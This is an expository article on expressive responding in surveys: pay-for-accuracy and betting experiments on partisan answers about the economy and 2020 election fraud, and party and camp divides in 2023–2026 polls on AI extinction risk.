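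### Testing whether partisans were sure

Stein and colleagues used their third study to find out whether partisans were confident or just guessing in their side's favor. They varied what participants could gain or lose by calling a claim true. Calling it false always paid nothing, so anyone in doubt had a safe option. If q is the probability that a participant gives to the claim, calling it true pays on average only when

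q > loss / (gain + loss)

| Gain if the claim is true | Loss if it is false | Call it true if q is above |
|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | $0.50 | 0.25 |
| $1.50 | $1.50 | 0.50 |
| $0.50 | $1.50 | 0.75 |

A conservative who is 55 percent sure of a claim that suits his side should call it true under the first two schemes but not under the third. If most partisans were like him, the third scheme should have removed most of the bias. Bias under that scheme was 39 percent lower than in the unpaid group on true claims and 44 percent lower on false ones. Under the first scheme, which encouraged people to call claims true, it was 27 percent lower on true claims and 36 percent lower on false ones.

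Caution may have reduced the bias a little, but most of it remained. Either many participants were more than 75 percent sure of claims that suited them, or they gave little thought to the stakes. Participants in the second study gave up an average of $7.20 each through biased answers, which also suggests that they were sincere, since that is a lot of money to forgo for the pleasure of cheering in an anonymous survey.

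These confident errors seem at odds with the 2012 experiment by Bullock and colleagues, where participants chose "don't know" for nearly half of their answers when they were paid for that response. The type of question may explain the difference. Most people can tell that they don't know how many points unemployment rose or fell. A general claim about immigration or crime is easier to judge from one's political outlook, and people may not notice that they know nothing specific about it.

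### Which answer matters more?

Malka and Adelman dispute the view of some commentators that evidence of cheerleading is good news for democracy because people who privately know the facts can still act on them. They doubt how much insincerity there is, and they also argue that people's factual claims often serve to justify political loyalties, so one claim can easily replace another. If payment makes a Republican admit that unemployment fell under a Democratic president, she can find another reason to oppose him, and the loyalty that guides her political behavior stays the same.

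Malka and Adelman apply this to the attack on the U.S. Capitol on January 6, 2021. Some Trump supporters may say the 2020 election was stolen without really meaning it. Malka and Adelman see no strong reason to expect them to behave differently from those who do mean it, because the same loyalty that leads them to make the claim also leads them to act. The two researchers therefore see advantages in surveys that let people express that loyalty.

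In 2019, Shanto Iyengar and colleagues pointed out that unpaid answers about the economy predict votes better than paid ones do, and suggested that paying people to be honest doesn't make their answers more sincere.

Graham replies that acting as if a claim is true doesn't make someone a believer. A measure of belief should record what people believe, even if another measure predicts their behavior better. Suppose two men join a protest over an allegedly stolen election, but only one of them thinks it was stolen. Unpaid answers might correctly predict that both will go, but evidence that the count was honest could change only the believer's mind.

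Graham is right about measurement, but the paid answer isn't better for every purpose. If congenial inference also shapes Ellen's vote, her unpaid answer shows how she reasons when nobody rewards her for accuracy, which is how people normally judge politics. Unpaid answers about headlines also reflect how people normally judge them, since nobody pays people to judge headlines correctly on social media. The paid answer is better under either theory for the narrower question of what information has reached Ellen, provided she didn't look up the answer or guess what the researchers wanted.

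Spending data can help test whether people act on their survey answers about the economy. If Republicans expect good times under a Republican president, they should be more willing to buy a car. Alan Gerber and Gregory Huber (2009) found that changes in taxable sales after presidential elections were related to how Republican or Democratic a county was, which is consistent with people acting on what they tell pollsters. Mary McGrath (2017) reexamined this result and found that it did not hold up.

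Atif Mian, Amir Sufi and Nasim Khoshkhou later compared surveys with administrative data on household spending. Economic expectations shifted sharply along party lines after the 2008 and 2016 elections, but spending did not. Some of the optimism and gloom may have been cheerleading. People may also have sincerely changed their minds about the national economy without expecting their own pay to change, which would have given them little reason to spend differently. That would fit the Gallup surveys, in which people's answers about their own finances were less partisan than their answers about the national economy.

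## What happens when respondents bet on the future?

Betting on the future is a pay-for-correct design in which nobody knows the answer yet. In 1988, an interviewer could have offered Ellen a dollar for correctly predicting the next month's unemployment rate, instead of asking what had happened since 1980. She couldn't have looked up the figure, because it didn't exist yet. She also would have had no reason to give the answer she expected the researchers to believe, because her payment would have depended on the published figure.

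Bets on future events let researchers use payment to study rumors and conspiracy theories, where respondents and researchers often trust different sources. Researchers only need a prediction that follows from the belief. Graham and Yair (2022), in *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie*, suggest that bets on whether Barack Obama would release his birth certificate could have tested how sincerely people doubted that he was born in the United States.

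Respondents can still look up other people's forecasts, which would bring the parties closer together much as looking up the answer would. A bet also tests only the prediction, not the belief behind it. Someone could be sure that Obama was born abroad and still bet that he would release a birth certificate, because they expected it to be forged.

### COVID-19 cases and the 2020 election

In *Polarization and Public Health* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues asked Americans early in the COVID-19 outbreak to predict how many cases there would be in April. According to Graham and Yair, paying respondents for accuracy did not change the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' predictions, which they take as a sign that the two groups sincerely disagreed about the threat. But few people had much basis for predicting case counts that spring, so many of the predictions may have been guesses.

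Graham and Yair studied the claim that fraud had decided the 2020 presidential election in four Mechanical Turk surveys between November 2020 and September 2021, using both bets and methods that don't involve payment. In the last survey, 5,005 people said whether Joe Biden had won only because of voter fraud, on a scale from 0 (he definitely would have won either way) to 1 (definitely due to fraud). Republicans averaged 0.40 and Democrats 0.15. Asking people to answer honestly didn't change this gap of 0.26. When the request also said that researchers sometimes find people choosing answers they don't believe, the gap was 0.02 wider, which could easily be due to chance.

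Their list experiment gave a similar result. When asked directly, 55.0 percent of Republicans agreed that Biden had won only because of fraud, and the estimate from the list was 52.7 percent. The margin of error on the difference is about 10 points, so the experiment could have missed insincere answers from as many as a fifth of the Republicans who agreed. In another survey, the researchers first let some people say how much fraud there had been, or whether electing Biden was the right decision. Neither question made Republicans less likely to say that fraud had decided the result.

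The bets were on two predictions by Donald Trump's allies. One, made in late November 2020, was that evidence of fraud would soon overturn the election result. Graham and Yair asked 1,049 people, nearly all of them Republicans, who would be president on January 21. They then let them choose between two tickets for a $100 drawing, one that paid out only if Trump was president that day and one that paid out only if Biden was. Among Republicans, 26.6 percent predicted Trump without money at stake and 20.9 percent chose the Trump ticket. About a fifth of those predicting a Trump presidency apparently didn't think it was the more likely outcome.

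Everyone in that study answered the unpaid question first, and some may have chosen the matching ticket just to be consistent. The second study avoided this problem by assigning people at random. In July 2021, people were spreading a rumor that Trump would return to office by the end of August. The researchers asked 4,885 people whether he would, and half of them answered by choosing a ticket for a $500 drawing.

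| Predicted that Trump would return by the end of August | Unpaid | Paid |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 14.9% | 14.5% |
| Democrats | 7.6% | 8.3% |
| Partisan gap, in points | 7.3 | 6.2 |

The change in the gap could easily be due to chance. When the unpaid Republicans then got the same choice of tickets, 13.8 percent bet on Trump's return. Graham and Yair conclude that more than 90 percent of the Republicans who predicted his return were sincere. The published version, *Expressive Responding and Belief in 2020 Election Fraud* (2024), concludes that nearly everyone who says fraud decided the election appears to believe it.

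The bets are weaker evidence for this than the honesty requests are. In the same July survey, over half of Republicans said Biden had won only because of fraud, but only about 15 percent predicted Trump's return, so the bet reveals little about most of the people who endorsed the claim. They may have believed in the fraud but doubted that any court would act on it, or they may have been cheering in a way this bet could not detect.

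Eight percent of Democrats also predicted Trump's return. Some may have feared it, but others were probably answering carelessly, even with money at stake. If Republicans were careless as often as Democrats, about half of the Republicans who predicted his return were answering carelessly too.

The stakes were small too. If the researchers drew one winner from everyone who took part, a ticket that was certain to be valid was worth about 10 cents in either study. A Republican who saw a 5 percent chance of Trump's return gave up only about 9 cents, on average, by betting on it. A committed cheerleader could easily have afforded that. But we can't dismiss the result just because the stakes were small, since rewards of this size changed many answers in Bullock and colleagues' 2008 experiment.

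### Economic forecasts after Trump's return

Economic statistics suit this design because the government publishes them on a schedule. Matthew Graham used them in *Expressive Responding and the Economy* (2025), an experiment that Dolan describes. In April and May 2025, a few months after Trump returned to office, Graham recruited over 2,800 American adults through Prolific, an online survey platform. They predicted economic growth, unemployment and inflation figures that the government had not yet released. A randomly chosen group could earn $2 for a correct number.

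Without payment, Republicans were 0.44 standard deviations more optimistic than Democrats. With payment, the gap was 0.38, which was not a statistically significant change. When Graham counted only whether people expected conditions to improve, stay the same or get worse, payment didn't change the gap at all. He concluded that the gap was "mostly genuine".

Paid participants spent longer on the questions and were more likely to look up information, so the money did affect them. Graham also had people write down their thoughts before they answered. If payment led people to weigh the evidence more fairly, paid participants' notes should have been more balanced, but the notes differed little between the groups. This is evidence against congenial inference as well as cheerleading, although people may not notice or write down everything that influences them.

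Graham acknowledges that he can't rule out small effects, but the experiment may not have been able to rule out fairly large ones either. With about 2,500 people divided evenly by party and payment, the difference between the paid and unpaid gaps would have a standard error of about 0.08. The margin of error would then include a reduction of up to half of the gap, well above the one-third reduction in the average study. Graham's estimate may be more precise if he used participants' earlier answers to reduce the noise.

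Rholes and Wabitsch (2026) studied only inflation forecasts and reached nearly the opposite conclusion in their preliminary paper, *When Talk Isn’t Cheap*. The paper reports two surveys on Prolific, one of 1,000 people in September 2024, when Biden was president, and one of 1,017 people in late March 2025, after Trump had returned to office. About half of the second group had also taken part in the first survey. Participants forecast inflation over the next year. They all got $2 immediately and a second payment a year later, either a fixed $4 or up to $10 depending on how close their forecast came to the official figure.

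The table gives their first forecasts, in percent. The researchers pulled in the most extreme values before calculating the means.

| | Democrats, unpaid | Democrats, paid | Republicans, unpaid | Republicans, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024, mean | 2.1 | 0.2 | 7.3 | 2.4 |
| September 2024, median | 2.0 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| March 2025, mean | 14.9 | 6.3 | −1.6 | −0.6 |
| March 2025, median | 5.0 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

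The parties traded places when the presidency changed hands, as they do in ordinary polls. Payment cut the gap between the means by more than half in both surveys. Rholes and Wabitsch prefer a measure that uses every forecast, which amounts to ranking each party's forecasts from lowest to highest and averaging the distance between forecasts of the same rank. By this measure, payment for the first forecast cut the distance between the parties from 8.6 to 2.2 points in September and from 18.2 to 6.1 in March, or by about 70 percent. Rholes and Wabitsch attribute most partisan disagreement about inflation to "cheap talk", by which they mean that people report beliefs they don't hold, because nothing is at stake.

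Their best evidence is that payment mainly affected supporters of the party out of power. It made Republicans' forecasts much less extreme in September and Democrats' much less extreme in March, but had smaller effects on supporters of the president's party. If payment only stopped people from answering carelessly, there would be no obvious reason for the larger effect to shift from Republicans to Democrats when the presidency changed parties.

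Independents fit this explanation less well. In September 2024, payment lowered their mean forecast from 8.4 to 3.4 percent, about as large a drop as among Republicans. Some independents lean Republican, but they probably exaggerated less for partisan reasons than Republicans did. Payment seems to have reduced something besides partisan exaggeration, perhaps a general habit of typing an alarming number when asked about prices.

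Payment also made people more careful. Among participants who could earn money for a later forecast, those who were also paid for the first one were 13 percentage points less likely to round it. If a Democrat answers 15 percent because everything seems to be getting worse, but thinks again and answers 5 percent when paid for accuracy, the first answer was not necessarily a lie.

Looking up forecasts probably isn't the main explanation, at least for March. The Federal Reserve's projection, which participants saw only after their first forecast, was 2.7 percent. If most paid participants had looked up a forecast like this, the parties' medians should have been close together, but they were 4 percent for Democrats and 2 percent for Republicans.

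After seeing the projection, everyone forecast again. Without payment for accuracy, Democrats moved about 95 percent of the way from their own forecast to the Fed's, other things being equal, and Republicans about 88 percent. When respondents were paid for the accuracy of both forecasts, each party moved about 90 percent of the way. An unpaid experiment would have suggested that Republicans discount the Fed, but they may only have been reluctant to say they agreed with it. Even when paid, however, supporters of the president's party gave the projection more weight than their opponents did.

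### Why the two economic experiments disagree

Graham's experiment and the second survey by Rholes and Wabitsch took place on the same platform within about two months of each other, and both concerned the economy under the same president. Democrats are unlikely to have gone from mostly pretending in March to mostly answering sincerely by May.

Part of the answer may be that payment changes how extreme people's forecasts are more than which way they lean. A Democrat who lowers her inflation forecast from 30 percent to 6 greatly reduces the average gap, but she still expects inflation to get worse, so Graham's simpler scoring, which counts only the direction, would show no change. The medians in March 2025 are consistent with this explanation. Extreme answers barely affect a median, and the gap between the medians fell from 3.2 points to 2.0. That is a drop of a bit over a third, close to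 the average effect of payment on questions about known facts.

The payment rules also differed. Suppose a Democrat thinks inflation is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 7 percent. If she earns $2 only for the correct number, as in Graham's experiment, she is as likely to win with 6 as with 4, so she loses nothing by exaggerating. If her payment depends on how close she comes, she should expect to earn less by exaggerating. Her forecast would miss by 1.5 points on average if she says 4, by 2.2 if she says 6 and by 11 if she says 15. This rule discourages extreme answers even from people who are very unsure. Nobody has compared the two rules in one experiment, so this explanation is untested.

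Democrats had honest reasons to expect more inflation than Republicans did in early 2025. Binder, Couture and Smit also found that Republicans expected much lower inflation after Trump took office. When people explained in their own words what would affect inflation, they mentioned tariffs and Trump most often. People who disagree about whether tariffs raise prices will make different forecasts even if they all want to be accurate.

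### Sincere disagreement or uncertainty?

The studies show no consistent difference between how much payment moves forecasts and how much it moves answers about known facts, so they don't give us reason to conclude that people disagree more sincerely about the future than about the past.

| Study | Prediction | Time until the outcome | Reward | Effect of payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allcott and colleagues | COVID-19 cases in April 2020 | About a month | Money for accuracy | No effect on the gap |
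| Graham and Yair, first bet | Trump still president in January 2021 | Under eight weeks | $100 drawing | A fifth fewer Republicans predict it |
| Graham and Yair, second bet | Trump's return by the end of August 2021 | One to two months | $500 drawing | No clear effect on the gap |
| Graham | Growth, unemployment and inflation | Until the official release | $2 | Gap 14% smaller, possibly by chance |
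| Rholes and Wabitsch | Inflation over the next year | A year | Up to $10 | Distance between the parties about 70% smaller |

Without the inflation study, payment would seem to affect forecasts less than it affects answers about known facts, where it removes about a third of the partisan gap. The inflation study had the longest horizon, let people type any number, and offered a maximum reward five times Graham's. Any of these differences could explain why its result stands out.

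A weak effect is hard to interpret because payment does little to change the answers of people who are convinced, but also of people who are unsure, such as a Republican who gave Trump a 45 percent chance of staying in office. To separate convictions from guesses, Bullock and colleagues paid people who answered "don't know", and Stein and colleagues varied what people could lose. None of the five studies in the table is known to have done either.

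Graham and Yair have the most evidence on this question, though it comes from unpaid answers. The Republicans who said fraud had decided the election were about evenly split between "definitely" and "probably". When the researchers interviewed the same people again in May 2021, Republicans who had first said "definitely" averaged 0.91 on the scale from 0 to 1, and those who had said "probably" averaged 0.63. Republicans who had been certain of Trump's earlier claim that millions voted illegally in 2016 averaged only 0.64 when asked again. The "definitely" answers about 2020 were therefore unlikely to be passing guesses. But respondents who lie to support their party can also give the same answer twice, so stable answers are stronger evidence against guessing than against lying.

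To separate these explanations, researchers could run one experiment in which they ask people for a probability, pay them according to its accuracy, offer some of them money for admitting that they don't know, and interview everyone again later. Convinced partisans should turn down the money for "don't know" and give similar probabilities both times. People who are guessing should take the money, and cheerleaders should change their answers once the payment for accuracy is large enough.

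Every outcome in these studies was at most about a year away. Rholes and Wabitsch assumed that people value money paid a year from now at only 80 percent of its face value. At that rate, $10 payable in 2100 would be worth less than a thousandth of a cent today. People also have less evidence about more distant events, so more of their answers should be guesses. No one has tested how payment affects partisan forecasts of events decades away.

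## Do answers about AI catastrophe divide by party or camp?

A respondent can use a survey answer to support her party only if she knows which answer supports it. In 1988, Ellen knew at once that answering "worse" made Reagan look bad. If an interviewer asked her in 2026 whether AI might wipe out humanity, she would first have to work out which answer helps the Democrats, and she might not be able to.

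In *The Expressive Value of Answering Survey Questions*, Graham and Huber (2022) ran a survey experiment that let participants choose whether to answer additional questions. People who choose to answer more questions presumably enjoy it or find it worthwhile. Most respondents got some expressive benefit, and it was greatest on topics that people easily connect with party politics. The benefit also seemed to come more from within the respondent than from a wish to be heard by others, so promising anonymity may do little to reduce it.

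People who chose to answer questions about politicized rumors gave more partisan answers than people who declined them. Similarly, if a survey invitation mentions AI, people with strong views on it may be more willing to take part, which would make the public look more divided than it is.

In the model that Bullock and colleagues used, c, the taste for cheering, is higher when a question is connected to party politics. If few people see human extinction as a party matter, c should be small for most people. But even a small c can determine the answer of someone who has no idea. Most people have little basis for judging whether AI will end humanity, so even a weak association with a party could change many people's answers.

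### Whose answer is "high risk"?

By autumn 2026, Democrats who followed the news had some reason to think "high risk" was their side's answer. Donald Trump had called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, which carries ABC News's report on its October poll with the Washington Post and Ipsos. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities.

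Other signals did not follow party lines. Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, headlined a September forum in Washington where speakers called for a much tougher response to AI (Common Dreams, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*). A Republican who admires both Trump and Bannon has no obvious party answer to give. Heads of AI companies were also warning about the technology, and few voters would place them firmly in either party.

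Neither party has a clear advantage on AI. In April, when voters had to choose which party would handle AI better, 51 percent chose the Democrats and 46 percent chose the Republicans (Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*). In the October ABC poll, 26 percent trusted the Democrats more, 19 percent trusted the Republicans more and 49 percent trusted neither. But someone who trusts neither party may still know what Trump thinks of the warnings and want to contradict him.

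### Party gaps in the polls

Two polls from 2023 provide a baseline. i24NEWS's *Majority of Americans fear AI puts humanity’s future at risk* covers a Reuters/Ipsos survey from May, and WIOD's *Poll* (2023) covers a YouGov survey from August. The 2026 sources include a YouGov survey from about March on whether any technology might end the human race, University of Wisconsin–Madison's *AI Topline 1* (2026), and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), which covers a September poll for Politico by the research firm Public First. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers another September survey.

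The gap in the table is the Democratic percentage minus the Republican percentage, so a positive number means Democrats were more worried. Reuters/Ipsos and Politico compared voters for the two presidential candidates instead of party members.

| Poll | What respondents said | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, May 2023, over 4,400 adults | Worried about AI's risk to humanity | 60% | 70% | −10 | i24NEWS |
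| YouGov, August 2023, registered voters | AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race | 75% | 78% | −3 | WIOD |
| YouGov, about March 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that a technology will end the human race | 46% | 37% | +9 | YouGov |
| University of Wisconsin, published July 2026 | AI is at least somewhat risky for society | 85.2% | 84.2% | +1 | University of Wisconsin–Madison |
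| Politico/Public First, September 13–15, 2026, 2,064 adults | At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 72% | 61% | +11 | The Blaze |
| Economist/YouGov, September 18–21, 2026 | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | +24 | YouGov |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 9–13, 2026, 2,545 adults | High risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 40% | 24% | +16 | The Pulse of NH |

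The Politico percentages are sums of three answer options. The Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet's article on the same poll, *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*, gives 70 and 60 percent. Rounding probably explains the difference.

The October poll has the most direct question about extinction. ABC put several of its questions to only half the sample. Even if this was one of them, the margin of error on the 16-point gap would be about 7 points, so Democrats were very probably more worried than Republicans.

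In the Politico poll, the size of the gap between Harris and Trump voters depends on which answers are counted. In each group, 17 percent said that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, but 26 percent of Harris voters and 17 percent of Trump voters chose the next option down, a "significant" risk. A Harris voter who wanted to make Trump's policy look reckless had little reason to stop at "significant", so the equal shares choosing the most extreme answer are some evidence against widespread cheerleading. The evidence is not strong, because a cheerleader may prefer an exaggeration that sounds believable. Some of the 17 percent may also have been joking or careless, and if both groups were careless equally often, this would bring their shares closer together.

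The gap in the Wisconsin survey looks unusually small. Nearly everyone agreed with the statement, which leaves little room for a difference, but this could be only part of the reason. If worry about AI follows a bell curve in each party, and the Democrats' curve is shifted far enough toward worry to match the October poll, where the figures were 24 percent for Republicans and 40 percent for Democrats, then a question on which 84 percent of Republicans call AI risky should have about 93 percent of Democrats agreeing. The gap would be 9 points instead of 1. People may divide less by party over whether AI is risky for society, which could mean lost jobs or false information, than over whether it could kill everyone. The parties may also have moved apart after the survey.

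Other researchers also found little division. Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and decision-making, asked people about 16 possible problems with AI and found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on their overall concern, though conservatives worried slightly less about inequality and discrimination. CBS News polled 2,051 people in mid-September and reported in *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) that views on AI did not closely follow age or party.

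Answers vary more with the wording of the question than with party. In late September, 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). In the Politico poll, 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. In ABC's October poll, 33 percent said the risk of extinction was high. In a survey that ended in early June, 27 percent of registered voters called extinction likely (Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026)). The highest and lowest of these figures are 46 points apart, nearly twice the largest party gap in the table.

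Respondents also have to decide what a question about concern means. One woman may think there is a 2 percent chance of extinction and be very concerned, because 2 percent is a lot when everyone could die. Her neighbor may think the chance is 20 percent but not worry about something he can't control. "High risk" has the same problem, since two people who both believe the chance is 5 percent could disagree about whether that is high. If Democrats are more willing than Republicans to call a given danger high, a party gap can appear even when their estimates are the same and no one is answering to support their party.

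### How the gap compares with older divisions

The October poll included several other questions about AI, so gaps can be compared across questions among the same respondents or random halves of them.

| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disapprove of Trump's handling of AI | 92% | About 32% | About 60 |
| High risk that AI increases economic inequality | 66% | 36% | 30 |
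| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 80% | 54% | 26 |
| Oppose a new data center in their community | 81% | 58% | 23 |
| High risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| AI is bad for society | 63% | 47% | 16 |
| High risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions | 68% | 55% | 13 |

The Republican figure in the first row is an estimate. According to The Pulse of NH, about six in ten Republicans identify with Trump's MAGA movement, and 80 percent of those approve of his handling of AI. Among other Republicans, 50 percent disapprove. This means at most about 32 percent of all Republicans disapprove.

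The order of the rows fits Graham and Huber's finding. The gap is by far the largest on the question that names Trump, followed by the one on inequality, which Democrats and Republicans argued about long before AI became a concern. Extinction is near the bottom. Its gap is close to the average on the factual questions in Graham's pooled studies, and well below the 67-point gap between Democrats and MAGA Republicans in YouGov's May 2026 figures on whether the economy is getting worse.

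However, a wide gap need not come from expressive responding. Democrats may really expect AI to make the rich richer, and people can sincerely approve or disapprove of Trump. The table shows which questions people connect with party politics, but not how many answers differ from what respondents think.

An Associated Press poll in the autumn shows a similar contrast. About three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said that AI was developing too fast, an issue on which Trump had taken a side by opposing a slowdown. Yet most people in both parties thought it important for the government to keep AI under human control, as Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reports. The parties may agree about the danger and disagree about Trump's remedy, but broad agreement that control is important is weak evidence of this because it is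 an easy thing to say.

### A change of sign since 2023

Republicans were slightly more worried than Democrats in 2023, but Democrats are clearly more worried in 2026. The questions in the first table differ too much to measure the change precisely, but a longer series by ideology shows a similar shift. In April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were about the possibility "that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned that year. By September 2026, 61 percent of liberals and 44 percent of conservatives were concerned.

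Nearly all of this change came from liberals. If conservatives had simply adopted Trump's position, their concern should have fallen, but it didn't. His opposition may still have had an effect. Conservatives heard the same alarming news in 2026 as everyone else and might have become more worried without him, but nobody can observe that. Some of the difference may also reflect changes over the three years in who calls themselves liberal or conservative.

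It is harder to say whether the gap grew during 2026. The September and October gaps on human extinction or destruction, 11 and 16 points, are larger than the 9 points from about March, but the March question was about technology in general, so the wording could explain the entire rise. To find out when the gap changed, a pollster would have to ask the same question of the same kind of sample before and after Trump and Sanders took their positions.

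The reversal resembles what happens to opinions about the economy. Dolan quotes Matthew Graham on the months after the 2024 election, when Democrats became much more negative about the economy and Republicans much more positive. The party out of power has also been more worried about AI, with Republicans more worried under Biden and Democrats more worried under Trump. The shift in opinions about the economy was larger, though, and both parties changed their views.

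Cheerleading could produce this reversal, but so could sincere beliefs. The chance of an AI catastrophe depends partly on what governments do, so a Democrat who thinks Trump will let companies build whatever they like has an honest reason to give a higher number than she gave under Biden. Ellen's question about unemployment is different because the president's party could not change a figure the government had already published.

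Religion may have contributed to the 2023 gap. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 32 percent of Evangelical Christians strongly agreed that AI endangers humanity, compared with 24 percent of non-Evangelical Christians. Evangelicals are more likely to be Republicans, and some may have had religious reasons for their answer, unrelated to Biden.

Democrats have also become more hostile to AI on other grounds. In a September 2026 AP poll, about two-thirds of them were highly concerned about its effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025, according to Common Dreams. About four in ten Republicans were highly concerned. A Democrat who is angry about a data center near her town may choose "high risk" of extinction because it is the strongest complaint available. That would be response substitution, as in Graham and Yair's experiments, but she would be expressing dislike of AI, and party loyalty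 would play at most an indirect part.

### Worried and sceptical camps

People can also be loyal to a camp, a group defined by its stance on AI risk rather than by party. The worried camp gives a high probability of catastrophe and the sceptics give a low one, so a respondent can know which answer supports his side without following politics.

Most of the public probably belongs to neither camp. In the survey that Jain describes, 27 percent of voters called extinction from AI likely, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters called extinction likely but did not name AI as a top issue. They may have been guessing, thinking of a distant future, or feeling powerless. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom the AP interviewed, brought up the *Terminator* films and said he had no way to control what happens. His main worry about AI was losing his job.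 Someone like him might choose "high risk" in a poll without feeling loyal to people who campaign against AI.

Camp loyalty is a more serious possibility among experts, forecasters and activists. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a 2024 report by Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 participants in two groups. One group was made up of experts who worried about AI. The other was made up of sceptics, mostly "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. The worried group put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, while the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent.

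The two groups discussed their reasons at length and looked for questions about events before 2030 that would change their minds. Neither group moved much toward the other. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the 20-point gap between them by only about 1 percentage point.

Sincere people could easily behave this way. Under the formula that Bartels took from Bayes' rule, if the participants' old beliefs are ten times as precise as what they learn from the discussion, 91 percent of the gap between them remains, so a gap of 20 points shrinks only to about 18. Both groups had thought about the subject before, so they may have learned little from a few more weeks of argument. They may also disagree about what counts as evidence. For example, a sceptic may start from how rarely predictions of doom come true, and a worried expert from how hard it would be to control a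 system more capable than its makers.

Loyalty to a camp would produce the same result. A worried expert who lowers his estimate to 2 percent gives his opponents a quotation to use against his colleagues, and a sceptic who raises his to 5 percent does the same for the other side. Either may therefore hide a change of mind. Or, as in congenial inference, each may listen mainly for flaws in the other's arguments and end the discussion sincerely convinced that he was right. Fear, politeness and career worries can also shift a stated probability, but they are separate motives from loyalty.

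Researchers record a person's party separately from his answer about unemployment, so a gap between the parties is a finding. These 22 people, however, were chosen because they disagreed about AI risk, so a gap at the start was guaranteed, and only what happened to it afterwards is informative. If their first estimates had been hasty guesses, some would have been extreme by chance, and the participants should have drifted closer when they thought again. They stayed apart, so their views were probably stable, but loyalty could also have kept them stable.

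One result from the same report counts against simple cheerleading. When the question covered a thousand years and a broader set of harms, including extinction, a major fall in population and very low well-being, the sceptics gave a 30 percent chance and the worried group 40 percent. A sceptic who only wanted to defend AI would be unlikely to give such a high figure. Still, the camps argue mostly about this century, so a sceptic may be able to concede risks in the distant future without feeling disloyal.

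Polls and discussions like these can measure a gap but can't separate its sincere and expressive parts, because researchers treat all the respondents alike. A direct test would give a randomly chosen group less reason to answer out of loyalty. For the party gap, researchers could let half of the respondents rate Trump's handling of AI before they judge the risk of extinction. For the gap between camps, they could let half say whether they want companies to slow down before giving a probability. If the two sides' answers were closer together in that half than in the other, some of the original gap probably came from respondents expressing their views on Trump or regulation.

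## Why can no correct answer about AI catastrophe be paid for?

A researcher could try to find out whether the worried and sceptical camps mean what they say by paying some of them for accuracy. Suppose she offers $100 for correctly answering whether AI will cause human extinction. If it does, no one will be alive to pay or collect the prize. Respondents can only ever be paid for answering no, which gives even those who think extinction is likely a reason to deny it.

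### Money after the end of the world

The Forecasting Research Institute faced this problem in 2022, when it held a contest on threats to humanity. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.4 percent chance of causing extinction by 2100, and the median expert gave it 3 percent. Some readers wondered whether superforecasters, who are used to competing for prizes, had given low forecasts because nobody could collect a prize after extinction. The contest counted any fall in world population below 5,000 as extinction, so a few winners could in principle have survived, but they would have had little use for the money. *The Extinction Tournament*, an article about the results, mostly dismisses the readers' worry, partly because the organizers gave most of the prize money for other things, such as persuading fellow participants or predicting smaller disasters that might come first. This defense is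 fair, but it works only because so little money depended on the extinction forecasts.

People do bet on the end of the world, by having the optimist pay first. In *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Caplan (2017) announced that he had paid Yudkowsky, who is well known for worrying about AI catastrophe, $100. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 2030. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports a second bet with the same deadline, in which he paid Greg Colbourn $250 and will receive $500 if he wins.

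Each of these bets is also a loan, so they reveal less about beliefs than they seem to. The interest above inflation is about 5.5 percent a year on the first and nearly 20 percent on the second. Someone who would otherwise borrow at 10 percent above inflation should accept the first even if he doesn't fear AI, but should accept the second only if he thinks the chance of doom is over a quarter. People can also bet to show support for a side. In the discussion of a €10,000 bet between Colbourn and a different optimist, *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us*, the worried side calls the bet's "signalling value" important.

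### No deadline, or one too far away

Many survey questions about AI catastrophe name no year. In 2023, for example, YouGov asked whether AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. Even if humanity is still here in 2500, AI could threaten it later, so a pollster can never declare that the answer is no.

Paying for correct answers is also a problem when a catastrophe leaves survivors. A 2023 survey of AI experts asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", according to *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk*. Survivors could see that they had lost control of their future, but they could not yet know that the loss was permanent.

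A question about extinction by 2100 has a deadline, but few of today's respondents will live to see it. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes this as a conflict between rigor and relevance. The questions that matter most to policymakers may take decades to resolve, and by then it may be too late to act on the answers.

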